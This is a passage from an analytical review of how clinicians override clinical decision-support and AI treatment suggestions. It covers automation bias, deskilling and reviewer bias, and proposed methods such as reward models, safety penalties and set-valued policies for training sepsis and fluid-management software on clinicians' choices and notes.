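*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) hints at this problem. Health workers at two Nigerian clinics wrote a plan for each patient, read a language model's feedback and could then revise the plan. They had to explain any model error they reported. They reported errors in only 0.5 per cent of visits, yet at the end of the study 10 of the 18 who answered the question said the model had made some. The investigators suggest that the compulsory explanation may have discouraged health workers from reporting errors.

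Menus can also record plans instead of objections. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, which concerns treatment of high blood pressure in kidney disease, clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts. The most common reason was that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement. This is sensible if they did, which someone can check in the record. The 98 typed comments were more revealing. Some clinicians wrote that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug, and others that a different doctor was responsible for the treatment.

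Comments are a biased sample because people mostly write them when something has annoyed them. They are a poor basis for estimating how common each reason is, but a good way to find broken rules. Aaron and colleagues (2019), in *Cranky Comments*, read the comments on 120 alert rules and found that 62 of the rules were broken. The number of comments on a rule did not help predict whether it was broken. Searching the comments for irritated language worked much better, and 16 of the 20 rules it ranked highest were broken.

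Reading thousands of comments takes time, so researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center tried using a language model to summarise them. *Why do users override alerts?* covers 3,919 comments from one year on eight of the hospital's alerts.

The faults are often mundane. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to check a patient's home medicines that appeared if doctors opened the list before the pharmacists had finished their part. Another alert, about suicide risk, relied on old diagnoses in the patient's record instead of the reason for admission. Clinicians who overrode these alerts were probably right, and retraining them would not have fixed the faults.

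The remaining option is to infer the reason from the record. This takes none of the clinician's time and covers every override. If software suggests a drug that can raise potassium and the patient's potassium is already high, the reason for the override is fairly obvious. But the record won't contain a surgeon's remark that prompted an override, and an analyst can usually find some abnormal reading that offers a plausible but false explanation.

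Some reasons are also ones that clinicians would rather not give. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, divide overrides by cause:

- The clinician knows something about the patient that the software doesn't.
- The clinician has the same information and disagrees.
- There is no time or staff to carry out the suggestion.
- A hospital protocol requires something else.
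- The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to give the treatment.

Few people will click "I don't know how to do this". A supervisor might suspect that a nurse lacks a skill if the nurse declines one particular treatment for every patient but follows most other suggestions. The classification comes from its authors' work at a company that manages chronic disease, and they have not yet published a test of it.

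For most suggestions, a short optional menu with a comment box seems the best compromise, provided the software fills in everything it can. Clinicians in the AFM study gave much more detail, with 24 categories of reason for declining fluid, but busy staff are unlikely to do so outside a trial.

### Reviewing a sample without knowing the outcome

Even a good reason may not justify the override, so experienced clinicians need to review a sample of cases, which should include some where clinicians followed the suggestion. Suppose ward C overrides only 10 of its 200 suggestions, and all 10 are bad. Reviewers who read only the overrides would give ward C a perfect score and ward A 60 per cent. But ward C followed 30 bad suggestions, whereas ward A followed 4 and treated slightly more patients correctly (172 compared with 170).

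Followed suggestions usually outnumber overrides, so reviewers can read a smaller share of the followed suggestions and adjust the totals to correct for this. If they read half of the overrides and a tenth of the followed suggestions, they count each override they read twice and each followed suggestion they read ten times.

Reviewers should see only what the clinician could have known at the time. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, gave 112 anaesthetists case histories written in two versions, which differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was permanent. A reviewer who knows that a patient died after the clinician declined a suggested bolus will probably find fault with the decision, even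 if it was reasonable.

It is also best to hide which treatment came from the software and to show the two treatments in random order. In the Nigerian study, physicians tended to judge the first plan they read more harshly. For the first few weeks, a software error always put the unassisted plan first, so Abaluck and colleagues had to leave those visits out of the physicians' ratings, which reduced the number of patients from 660 to 491.

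At least two people should review each case independently. Researchers measure how consistent they are with kappa:

kappa = (how often reviewers agree − how often they would agree by chance) ÷ (1 − how often they would agree by chance)

Kappa measures how much two reviewers agree beyond chance. If they reach the same verdict on 80 per cent of overrides and chance alone would produce 50 per cent, kappa is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. In the medication-alert studies, kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, which is excellent. In the Penda study, where physicians judged whether a visit contained a clinical error, it was only 0.22 to 0.29, despite training and worked examples.

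The medication reviewers had an easier job because they applied detailed written criteria to narrow questions, such as whether an earlier prescription showed that the patient tolerated the drug. Written criteria make reviewers more consistent, but if the criteria are wrong, they will all make the same mistake. Reviews of fluid or vasopressor doses will probably be more like Penda's, since specialists disagree about the treatment itself. The form should let reviewers answer that both choices were reasonable, and a third reviewer can settle the remaining disagreements.

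A more serious problem is that reviewers read notes and do not see the patient. In Nigeria, physicians examined each patient themselves before rating the health workers' plans. For 59 of these patients, academic doctors also rated the plans from the written records alone. The academic doctors found that the share of plans with errors was 16 percentage points lower among those that health workers had revised with the model's help. The physicians who had examined the patients found a difference of only 4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

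Much of the gap seems to involve patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic doctors may have understood the long-term risks better, or the physicians may have known which patients were unlikely to keep taking the tablets. We can't tell which group was right. Language models are good at writing thorough notes, and a review based only on notes may reward thorough notes more than good treatment.

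### What clinicians do with advice at work

TREWS, an early-warning system for sepsis developed at Johns Hopkins, has some of the best records of how clinicians respond to its alerts. A clinician can open an alert, see which readings caused it and record whether the patient has sepsis. Smith reports in *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* that the system flagged nearly 32,000 cases at five hospitals over two years. Clinicians evaluated almost 90 per cent of these cases and confirmed sepsis in 38 per cent of the ones they evaluated.

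Clinicians rejected 62 per cent of the alerts they evaluated, or about 17,600. Judging by the patients' later records, most of these rejections were correct, because about 15,400 of them concerned people who did not have sepsis. The other 2,200 or so concerned people who did, so clinicians rejected 29 per cent of the true alerts they evaluated. They were more likely to reject true alerts for patients without the usual symptoms, who most need an early warning.

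Patients with sepsis got antibiotics nearly two hours sooner if a clinician confirmed the TREWS alert within three hours. Some of that difference may not be due to the alert, because doctors confirm and treat obvious cases faster.

According to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13 per cent of alerts from the widely used Epic Sepsis Model in 2023. The commentary attributes much of TREWS's better record to its developers' work with nurses and doctors from the start, though the two systems differ in many other ways.

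Penda's experience shows how much a hospital can change clinicians' response to the same software. During testing, staff found that acknowledging one red alert could set off another, trapping clinicians in a cycle of pop-ups. Penda fixed this before the rollout, then sped up the software, coached clinicians and told each of them how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20 per cent for clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 per cent for those without it. Korom and colleagues had physicians rate a sample of the study's 39,849 visits. In the main period, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it, but their patients were no more likely to say they felt better. OpenAI, whose model runs the tool, funded the study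 and took part in the analysis.

A randomised trial of AI Consult enrolled patients from April to July 2025, and its results appeared in 2026. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues asked experts to review 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated 92 per cent of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4 per cent as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in 284 of the 1,000 cases.

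If partial following counts as modification, 805 of these responses were overrides, and most of them were mistakes by the experts' standard. Even if the experts approved of none of the 195 cases in which clinicians followed the advice fully, they could have approved of at most 284 overrides, or 35 per cent. If they approved of all 195, they approved of only 89 overrides, or 11 per cent.

These mistakes should have given the tool many chances to help patients, but the trial found no clear benefit. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients with the tool and 2.0 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Treatment rarely failed in either group, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The experts, working from notes, may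 also have objected to omissions that made little difference to the patient.

Prompts can change what doctors prescribe. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *In INSPIRE Trials, Automated Prompts Reduced Unnecessary Prescribing of Extended-Spectrum Antibiotics* (2025) covers two large hospital trials of prompts that appeared when a doctor chose a stronger antibiotic than the patient was likely to need. Use of these antibiotics fell by 28 per cent for skin infections and 35 per cent for abdominal infections. In the skin infection trial, which included 60,725 patients, the prompts did not increase intensive care admissions or lengthen hospital stays. The trials compared hospitals with and without the prompts, so these results don't depend on anyone's judgement of individual overrides.

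### Automation bias

A low override rate can be as worrying as a high one. Singh and colleagues describe an imaginary clinician who accepts 95 per cent of recommendations because she accepts nearly everything. Her log looks like that of a clinician who checks each suggestion carefully and finds 95 per cent of them good. Her acceptance rate is therefore a sign of automation bias only if the reviewed sample shows that more than 5 per cent of the suggestions were bad.

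By the end of the Penda study, the clinicians who resolved red alerts most consistently had almost no visits that ended with one. They may have been the best clinicians, or the most compliant. Physicians found no treatment error in 32 per cent of the visits that ended with a red alert about treatment, so a clinician who tried to clear every alert would sometimes have had to change a sound plan. Ranking clinicians by how many alerts they resolve could therefore encourage automation bias.

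Response times are another clue. Someone who accepts a dose within a second of seeing it can't have checked it against the chart, although they may have already decided to give that dose. A trend is more informative. If the typical response time on a ward falls from 20 seconds to 2 and overrides almost disappear, but the software hasn't become more accurate, people have probably stopped checking.

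The most direct test is to give clinicians deliberately wrong suggestions and see who accepts them. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists breast scans with a suggested category, which was sometimes wrong. The least experienced chose the correct category for 80 per cent of scans when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Even the most experienced were correct for only 46 per cent of scans when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82 per cent when it was right. The intensive care doctors in the simulated sepsis cases did better, stopping 83 per cent of unsafe suggestions, but those suggestions involved extreme doses.

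Hospitals should plant errors only in simulations, where no patient could receive the treatment. They also need to plant many, because a clinician who catches all 10 planted errors could still miss about a quarter of such errors in general.

Frequent overriding doesn't prove that clinicians are checking the suggestions well, either. The Nigerian health workers followed only about a third of the model's recommendations, but they were barely better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. They were also very happy with the model and reported that it had helped them provide better care in 95 per cent of visits.

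### Loss of skill

Clinicians can catch bad advice only while they still know how to do the work themselves. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot polyps. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after.

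The drop is large for such a short period, but the study can't show that AI caused it. It compared different patients before and after the centres introduced AI, and did not assign them at random. The centres also carried out many more colonoscopies once they had AI, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. All 19 doctors were very experienced, so the effect on trainees could be larger or smaller. Spotting a polyp on a screen is also very different from choosing a dose of norepinephrine.

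Clinicians at Penda seemed to improve. The share of visits in which the software's first response was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent among clinicians with the tool, and stayed at 45 to 50 per cent among the others. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid common mistakes, but the clinicians may also have been learning to write notes that avoided a red response. Nobody switched the tool off to see whether the improvement lasted. A hospital worried about loss of skill would need to do that from time to time and have reviewers judge the decisions clinicians make without it.

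## Training the system on overrides

Once a hospital understands why clinicians override its software, developers can try to use the overrides to improve it. The simplest method, treating every override as evidence of a bad suggestion, would train the software to stop giving good advice that clinicians reject. Experts judged that clinicians often rejected good advice from AI Consult in Nairobi.

Singh and colleagues, whose five causes of override appear in the previous section, proposed a more careful method in April 2026. It adapts reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique for training chatbots in which people compare two answers and a model learns to give higher scores to the kind they prefer. An anaesthetist who sees a suggestion for fluid and gives phenylephrine instead has made a similar comparison while treating a real patient.

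The paper describes a method and reports no results. Its authors work at Altitude, a start-up that raised $5.4 million for technology to improve nurse practitioners' skills, according to STAT News' *As more nurses deliver primary care, an AI startup wants to guide* (2025). The company therefore has a commercial reason to interpret overrides as a sign that clinicians need help. The authors say the method grew out of problems they had in a live deployment, and that they are now testing some of its predictions.

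### The data the method needs

The method needs the kind of log described in the previous section, with each suggestion marked as accepted, modified or rejected. It also needs the clinician's identity, the context, and the patient's outcome at a fixed later time. For a fluid prompt, the outcome might be the change in stroke volume after ten minutes or kidney function after a week.

"Context" here includes how the organisation is paid. Singh and colleagues define the best treatment as the one with the highest combined clinical and economic value, so the same treatment can score differently under two payment contracts. A hospital that adapted the method for fluids and vasopressors would do better to limit the context to things like local protocols, because otherwise a treatment's score could rise when the hospital is paid more for it.

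The method's designers intended it for chronic disease and think that acute care yields sparser data. They estimate that a clinician with 200 long-term patients responds to 400 to 600 suggestions a week, so 50 clinicians would produce at least 500,000 records in six months. The clinician also sees the same patients again and can learn how they fared. In acute care, the designers argue, an override is usually a single event with little context and no follow-up.

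The nine-hospital study of AFM supports their point about quantity, since it produced only 2,550 prompts. Their point about follow-up applies less well to fluid, because AFM measures the response to a bolus within minutes, though only if the anaesthetist gives the bolus.

### What each cause should change

The method is meant to identify the cause of each override, because different causes call for different changes. The table shows how the five causes apply to fluids and vasopressors.

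| Cause | What should change | Example: declined fluid bolus | Example: changed vasopressor treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The data the software receives | The surgeon is about to release a clamp | The patient has had a brain bleed and needs an unusually high pressure |
| Clinical disagreement | The scores the software gives to treatments | The anaesthetist thinks a patient with normal pressure doesn't need fluid | The doctor wants to try more fluid before raising the norepinephrine |
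| Workflow | Nothing in the model, which should ignore the override | The anaesthetist is dealing with a blocked breathing tube | No infusion pump is free |
| Protocol | The software's information about local rules | The department restricts fluid during lung surgery | The unit requires a tube in an artery before staff raise the dose |
| Lack of skill | The estimate of the clinician's capability, and perhaps the help they receive | A trainee doesn't know how to interpret the stroke volume reading | A junior doctor has never started vasopressin, so raises the norepinephrine instead |

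An override is direct evidence about which treatment is better only when the clinician disagreed with the suggestion on clinical grounds. If the model lowered its score for fluid every time an anaesthetist was too busy to give it, it would learn that fluid is a bad treatment during emergencies.

Even when clinicians give a real reason for an override, it can be hard to classify. In the AFM study, the most common reason for declining fluid was normal blood pressure. Clinicians who gave this reason may have judged that the patient didn't need more blood flow, followed a departmental rule to treat only low pressure, or not understood that AFM isn't designed to correct blood pressure.

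Singh and colleagues would therefore train a classifier to estimate the probability of each cause. It would use the clinician's stated reason, the treatment they chose instead, their past overrides, and what more capable colleagues did in similar cases. For example, a doctor who avoids one drug in every patient is more likely to lack experience with it than one who avoids it only occasionally.

However, the comparison with capable colleagues requires an estimate of who is capable, and that estimate depends partly on the classifier. The paper suggests starting with hand-labelled examples and updating the classifier less often than the rest of the system. It acknowledges that it hasn't shown that the estimates will settle.

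### Turning choices into scores

The scores come from a reward model, a learned function that estimates how good each treatment is for a given patient state. To learn the scores from clinicians' choices, Singh and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for turning comparisons between pairs into a ranking:

probability of choosing a′ over r = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × [R(s, a′, c) − R(s, r, c)]))

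- r is the software's suggestion, such as 250 ml of fluid.
- a′ is the clinician's alternative, such as phenylephrine.
- s is the patient's state, and c is the context.
- R is the score the reward model gives a treatment in that state and context.
- β is a positive number that controls how strongly a difference in scores affects the choice.
- e is the mathematical constant 2.718.

Suppose phenylephrine scores 3 and fluid scores 2. If β is 1, a clinician will choose phenylephrine 73 per cent of the time. If β is 0.3, the clinician will choose it 57 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. If the two treatments have equal scores, the clinician will choose each 50 per cent of the time, whatever the value of β.

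Training uses the formula in reverse, starting with clinicians' choices and adjusting the scores to make those choices as likely as possible. An acceptance is harder to use than a rejection because the alternative is whatever the clinician would have done without the suggestion, which nobody observes.

The method gives β a different value for each clinician:

β = β₀ + β₁ × κ

Here κ (kappa, but unrelated to the measure of agreement between reviewers) is the clinician's estimated capability in one area of care, from 0 to 1. An anaesthetist might score 0.9 for fluid treatment and 0.4 for chronic pain. The constant β₀ gives even the least capable clinician some influence, and β₁ sets how much that influence grows with capability.

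The formula has a weakness that the paper doesn't discuss. Because β is always positive, the formula predicts that even the least capable clinicians will choose the better treatment more than half the time. Yet in one of the paper's illustrations, 80 per cent of early-career nurse practitioners reject a correct suggestion because they don't feel able to carry it out. The formula treats lack of skill as random error, but an inexperienced clinician may avoid a difficult treatment every time. Adding a term for how hard each treatment is to carry out could represent this better.

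### What a smaller dose adds

A modification gives more information than a refusal. If the software suggests norepinephrine at 0.12 micrograms per kilogram per minute and the doctor gives 0.10, the doctor has indicated that the suggestion was nearly right but the dose should be lower. A refusal wouldn't show whether the dose was slightly too high or the drug was wrong.

Singh and colleagues consider modifications by capable clinicians the most valuable data the system can collect. But their training formula uses only which of the two treatments the clinician preferred. They leave using the size and direction of the change to later research.

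A modified dose can also understate how much the doctor disagreed with the suggestion. In the simulated sepsis cases, some doctors moved part of the way towards a suggestion even when it was unsafe. Software that treated that dose as the doctor's own preference would be learning partly from its own suggestion. Asking doctors to enter a plan before they see the suggestion would avoid this, but it would take time.

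The first amount of fluid a clinician gives may be only part of what they plan to give. An anaesthetist who gives 100 ml instead of the suggested 250 ml may intend to check the patient and then give the rest. A system that treated 100 ml as the preferred total would learn to suggest too little.

### When most clinicians reject good advice

The main danger the method tries to prevent is what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias, in which software stops making a correct suggestion because many clinicians lack the skill to follow it. In their example, a nurse practitioner two years out of training knows that guidelines recommend a class of heart failure drugs but has never started anyone on one, so he refers his patient to a cardiologist. If enough clinicians do the same, the software will learn that referral is better than starting the drug.

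In the paper's example, 35 of 50 clinicians have a capability of about 0.2 and reject the suggestion. Suppose the other 15 have a capability of 0.9 and accept it, and each vote is weighted by a constant plus the clinician's capability.

| Weight of each vote | 15 acceptances | 35 rejections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for everyone | 15 | 35 | Rejection wins |
| 0.1 + capability | 15 × 1.0 = 15 | 35 × 0.3 = 10.5 | Acceptance wins |
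| 0.5 + capability | 15 × 1.4 = 21 | 35 × 0.7 = 24.5 | Rejection wins |

The same clinicians make the same choices in every row. Whether the software keeps the correct suggestion depends on a constant its developers choose, and the result changes when that constant passes about 0.33.

The paper's full formula favours the capable clinicians more than this simple vote does. It applies the weight twice, in the probability of each choice and again when adding up the evidence, so the weights in this example are in effect squared. With a constant of 0.5, acceptance would win by 29.4 to 17.2. Rejection would win only if the constant exceeded about 1.13. The correction is therefore more robust than the table suggests, but it still depends on the constants, and the paper doesn't specify what values to use or how to choose them.

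The same weighting can also preserve a bad suggestion. Suppose the 15 senior anaesthetists learned to give fluid generously and accept the software's prompts out of habit, while the 35 junior ones rightly decline them. With a constant of 0.1, the senior anaesthetists would still outweigh the junior ones by 15 to 10.5. Singh and colleagues call this problem amplification bias. They advise developers to compare the model with guidelines, other hospitals and patients' outcomes, because developers can't detect a mistake the experts share from the votes alone.

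Unjustified differences in how clinicians treat groups of patients pose a similar risk. If a highly rated doctor tends to reduce suggested opioid doses for Black patients, the method will give those reductions extra weight. According to the paper, the method needs fairness constraints before anyone uses it widely, but it doesn't have any yet.

### Estimating skill from the same choices

The votes can be weighted properly only if the capability estimates are right. Singh and colleagues would start with rough guesses based on credentials, specialty and years of experience, then alternate between two steps:

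1. Keep the treatment scores fixed and estimate each clinician's capability from how well those scores predict the clinician's choices. Predictable clinicians get high ratings.
2. Keep the capability estimates fixed and update the treatment scores, giving more weight to the clinicians with high ratings.

The authors suggest updating the capability estimates weekly and the treatment scores monthly. They expect both to improve with each round, until lack of skill is the main remaining reason for overrides.

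Step 1 measures agreement with the current model, which may be wrong. Suppose the model recommends too much fluid for patients with a failing right ventricle. In 100 such cases, an experienced anaesthetist rightly declines 40 suggestions, while a colleague who rarely checks them accepts 95. The model predicts that both will accept every time, so it correctly predicts the experienced anaesthetist's choice in 60 cases and the colleague's in 95.

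If capability were measured only as the share of a clinician's choices that the model predicted, the expert would score 0.60 and the colleague 0.95. With a constant of 0.1, the colleague's choices would count 1.5 times as much as the expert's in the next update. The model would then become more confident about giving fluid, and the expert would look even less capable.

Step 1 would also tend to give a high rating to the paper's hypothetical clinician who accepts nearly every suggestion, although the authors warn that her acceptances contain almost no information. They suggest watching for clinicians whose responses hardly vary and giving capability less influence at first. They also propose separating the ability to carry out a treatment from the tendency to choose what is best for the patient, but their training formulas still use a single number for both.

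Missing information causes a similar problem. An anaesthetist who notices things the monitor can't measure will be harder to predict than one who relies on the screen. The more observant anaesthetist will therefore get a lower rating unless the classifier attributes their overrides to missing information.

The method also needs clinicians whose capabilities differ. If all the clinicians in an intensive care unit have similar training and reject the same suggestion, their choices alone can't show whether they all lack a skill or the suggestion is bad.

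Singh and colleagues also propose showing the capability ratings to supervisors so they can see who needs support. This might help an inexperienced doctor get training, but clinicians who know that disagreement can lower their rating have a reason to accept advice they doubt. Overrides would then reflect clinicians' judgment less accurately, and the automation bias described in the previous section could get worse.

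### Checking the scores against outcomes

The proposed solution to the circularity is to check the finished model against patient outcomes. Developers keep some cases out of training and test whether the treatments the model rates higher are associated with worse outcomes. If they are, developers reject the model and retrain it with stronger starting assumptions about who is capable. Outcomes are used only for this check and don't enter the training formulas, so the model can't simply learn to pass it.

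This is a reasonable answer, but it requires developers to know whether the treatment caused the outcome. Doctors give norepinephrine to sicker patients, so a simple comparison of death rates could lead developers to reject a model that rightly favoured the drug.

The usual statistical corrections assume that the records include every important factor that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. This assumption is especially doubtful for overrides, because one of the main reasons clinicians override a suggestion is that they know something the record doesn't contain. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their check depends on such corrections, but they don't develop them.

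Even a sound check shows only that the scores are wrong, not why. If the model failed because senior doctors shared a bad habit, retraining it with more weight on their judgment would repeat the error. Some outcomes will also be missing because patients move to other hospitals or get worse in ways that nobody records.

### Why a withdrawn suggestion can't be corrected

Clinicians can still override a bad suggestion if the software keeps making it. But if the software wrongly stops making a suggestion, clinicians can no longer accept or reject it, so the method cannot detect the mistake.

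Suppose software makes 100 suggestions a week, and 20 of them are to start a vasopressor early. Doctors override 16 of those 20 and 8 of the other 80, so the overall override rate is 24 per cent. After training on these overrides, the software stops suggesting early vasopressors, and the override rate falls to 10 per cent. This doesn't show that the software has improved, because the rate would have fallen just as much if early vasopressors had been the right treatment for all 20 patients.

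Singh and colleagues give the example of an organisation that discourages referrals to cardiologists. Clinicians reject the software's referral suggestions, and after training on those rejections it makes fewer of them. The few patients who needed a specialist get worse, but their records show only that the heart failure worsened. The software's predictions match the clinicians' behaviour, so it appears to be working by every routine measure.

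Developers therefore need to keep a list of suggestions the software has stopped making. The authors recommend comparing that list with guidelines and occasionally bringing back low-scoring suggestions to test them on cases kept out of training. For vasopressors, showing these suggestions to reviewers would be safer than showing them to a doctor treating a patient. Doctors may also keep giving the treatment on their own initiative, and their patients' records could show how well it works, though it would be just as hard to separate cause from coincidence.

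### Adding safety rules that clinicians write

Developers can ask clinicians to define what the software should avoid, instead of inferring what they want from thousands of overrides. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did this for the AI Clinician, the sepsis policy trained on hospital records. Clinicians and safety engineers defined four situations in which a dose would be clearly too low or too high.

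| Patient's condition | Treatment they counted as unsafe | How often doctors had given it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 53.7% |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 mmHg | The highest vasopressor dose level | 2.5% |
| Low arterial pressure and low pressure in the large veins near the heart | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Normal or high arterial pressure, high pressure in those veins, and over 10 litres of fluid already retained | More than 240 ml of fluid an hour | 37.4% |

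The researchers then subtracted 30 points from the reward whenever a treatment in the training records matched one of these descriptions, and retrained the policy. They set the size of the penalty by trial and error. They wanted to discourage extreme doses while keeping the original goal of survival.

Across 984,269 data points in the training records, doctors chose an unsafe treatment 21,489 times. The original AI Clinician would have done so 20,079 times and the retrained version 18,929 times, 12 per cent less often than the doctors. The original version had already achieved more than half of that reduction. Compared with the original, the penalties cut unsafe choices by just under 6 per cent.

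The retrained policy still chose an unsafe treatment in 1.9 per cent of cases because a penalty discourages a choice without forbidding it. A hospital that considers a dose unacceptable should also have a rule that blocks it, whatever the policy's score. The University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), by two of the researchers, compares such a rule to one that stops a self-driving car from reversing into a wall. That prevents one obvious danger, but the car can still make other mistakes.

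The policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, while the doctors' treatment scored 0. Festor and colleagues expected some fall because the new reward includes penalties. But on the AI Clinician's original scale, a score of 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survived, so these figures are not credible forecasts of survival.

Rules written in advance have some advantages over learning from overrides. Anyone can read them, they don't require a rating of each clinician, and overrides can't accidentally remove a rule that most clinicians dislike. They also work before the software has made its first suggestion. But they cover only dangers that someone has thought of, and most disagreements about fluids and vasopressors concern ordinary doses.

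Even these extreme rules have exceptions. Doctors tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill, and may have decided to tolerate it. Some patients were probably receiving end-of-life care, despite efforts to exclude them. Others may have needed a very high pressure to keep blood flowing after a bleed around the brain. If the software's data don't include such conditions, the penalty will discourage the right treatment.

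People can read overrides and then use them to improve the system's rules. For example, the French anaesthetists refused some proposals because the readings were invalid, and an engineer could turn those refusals into a rule that blocks proposals when the signal is poor. Nobody would need to estimate the anaesthetists' capability or retrain the system on their votes.

### Learning preferences from clinical notes

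Hospital notes contain doctors' opinions about how treatment went, including treatment that no software suggested. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on the discharge summaries of 25,370 intensive care stays.

A language model read each summary and scored the patient's course from 1, for a sudden death that treatment might have prevented, to 5, for a good recovery. It also rated how much information the summary contained about sepsis treatment. The researchers then paired patients with different scores and used the Bradley–Terry formula to train a reward model to give the better course a higher reward. The reward for a whole course is the sum of the rewards for each four-hour step, so the policy gets feedback throughout treatment instead of only when the patient survives or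 dies.

To check the language model, three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries. The model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another (weighted kappa 0.91 and 0.92). Both figures are much higher than the agreement among physicians who judged errors at Penda Health, but scoring a patient's overall course is easier than deciding whether one dose was right.

The learned reward tracked some aspects of recovery better than a reward based only on survival, but it tracked deaths slightly worse. Its correlation with days free of organ support in the first week was 0.48, compared with 0.38 for the survival reward. Patients whose doctors' treatment was closer to what the resulting policy recommended also tended to recover faster and receive less fluid and vasopressor. A similar but weaker pattern appeared in 4,404 patients in Amsterdam.

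These are associations, as Tan and colleagues say. The policy mostly recommends modest doses for less ill patients, so the patients whose treatment differed most from it may be those who needed high doses because they were deteriorating. Their doctors could have treated them correctly, and departing from the policy would still have been associated with poor results. The researchers adjusted for several measures of illness at the start, but not for everything that later led doctors to raise the dose.

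A discharge summary also covers the whole stay rather than individual decisions. If a patient recovers well after receiving too much fluid on the first day, the reward model may attribute part of the recovery to the extra fluid. The doctor who writes the summary knows how the patient fared, which can affect how they judge earlier decisions.

Learning from notes avoids some of the problems with overrides. Nobody has to determine whether a clinician rejected advice through judgement or lack of skill. The software can also keep learning about a treatment it has stopped suggesting, as long as doctors still give it. But notes can't directly show what a doctor objected to in a particular suggestion, and that information is the main attraction of learning from overrides.

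### Offering more than one treatment

Some overrides happen only because the software insists on one answer when several are about equally good. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, trained a sepsis policy that offers every treatment within a chosen margin of the best. With a margin of 5 per cent, the rule is roughly:

offer a treatment if its estimated value ≥ 0.95 × the value of the best treatment

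If the best treatment is worth 80, the cut-off is 76. The software would also offer a treatment worth 77, but not one worth 70. A doctor could choose between the treatments worth 80 and 77 based on the patient's kidney function, the side effects or the drugs available, without overriding the software.

The calculation has to account for later treatment choices, because a series of slightly worse choices can add up to a much worse result. Tang and colleagues therefore assume that the clinician will always pick the worst treatment on the list at later steps. A treatment is listed only if its value stays within the margin under that assumption.

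They trained and tested the policy on the records of 20,940 patients. At the 5 per cent margin, half of the patient states had more than one option. On a scale from −100 for death to 100 for survival, the policy's estimated value was 84 or 90, depending on the estimation method. The estimate was about 92 for a policy that offered only the best treatment, and the patients' actual treatment scored 73. The researchers caution that such estimates have serious limitations.

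Patients with a better outlook had more options on average. Tang and colleagues suggest that the choice of treatment matters less when a patient is stable, but the rule may also explain part of the difference. It is stricter for patients with a poor outlook, because 5 per cent of 20 is only 1 point, while 5 per cent of 80 is 4.

Strangely, in some states the policy also treated very high doses of fluid and vasopressor as nearly equivalent to giving neither. The researchers think these patients may have been so ill that they would probably have died either way. Even if that is true, the options are nearly equivalent only in the outcome the software measures, and a doctor couldn't treat intensive treatment and no treatment as interchangeable.

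*Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that offer several treatments when the data can't reliably separate them. One method calculates a range for each treatment's likely result and removes a treatment only if its whole range lies below another treatment's range. If the estimated survival ranges are 84 to 92 per cent, 80 to 90 and 70 to 78, the software offers the first two. A treatment that doctors have rarely tried could have a range of 40 to 95 per cent and would also stay on the list, so a long list may just mean there is little evidence.

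The value of such a list depends on how clinicians choose from it. Suppose it contains one treatment with 80 per cent survival and another with 60 per cent. Average survival will be 70 per cent if clinicians choose at random, and 75 per cent if they choose the better treatment three times out of four. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues can't observe how doctors would respond to the new lists, so they calculate one figure for random choice and another based on doctors' past choices.

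They applied the method to massive blood transfusion after accidents, using 32,480 training records. Their preferred version left the decision open for 15 per cent of the 6,679 test patients. The lists showed where the evidence was unclear, but the estimated results were close to those of the doctors' own decisions, with no clear improvement in survival.

Real doctors may not use the extra choice well. In the online sepsis experiment, showing doctors several options barely changed how often they made the best choice. Lists would probably reduce the override rate, since any choice from the list counts as following the software, but treatment might not improve.

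### Adjusting to the patient's response

Software can also learn from the current patient's response to treatment. AFM, for example, lowers its prediction when earlier boluses have raised stroke volume less than expected. It checks the prediction against measured stroke volume, so it doesn't need to estimate the anaesthetist's skill or infer why they accepted the bolus.

Training on overrides works best when the patient's response is quick and easy to measure, as with stroke volume after fluid or blood pressure after a change in norepinephrine. Survival from sepsis comes too late to guide the next dose, and pain relief is harder to measure because it depends on the patient's own report.

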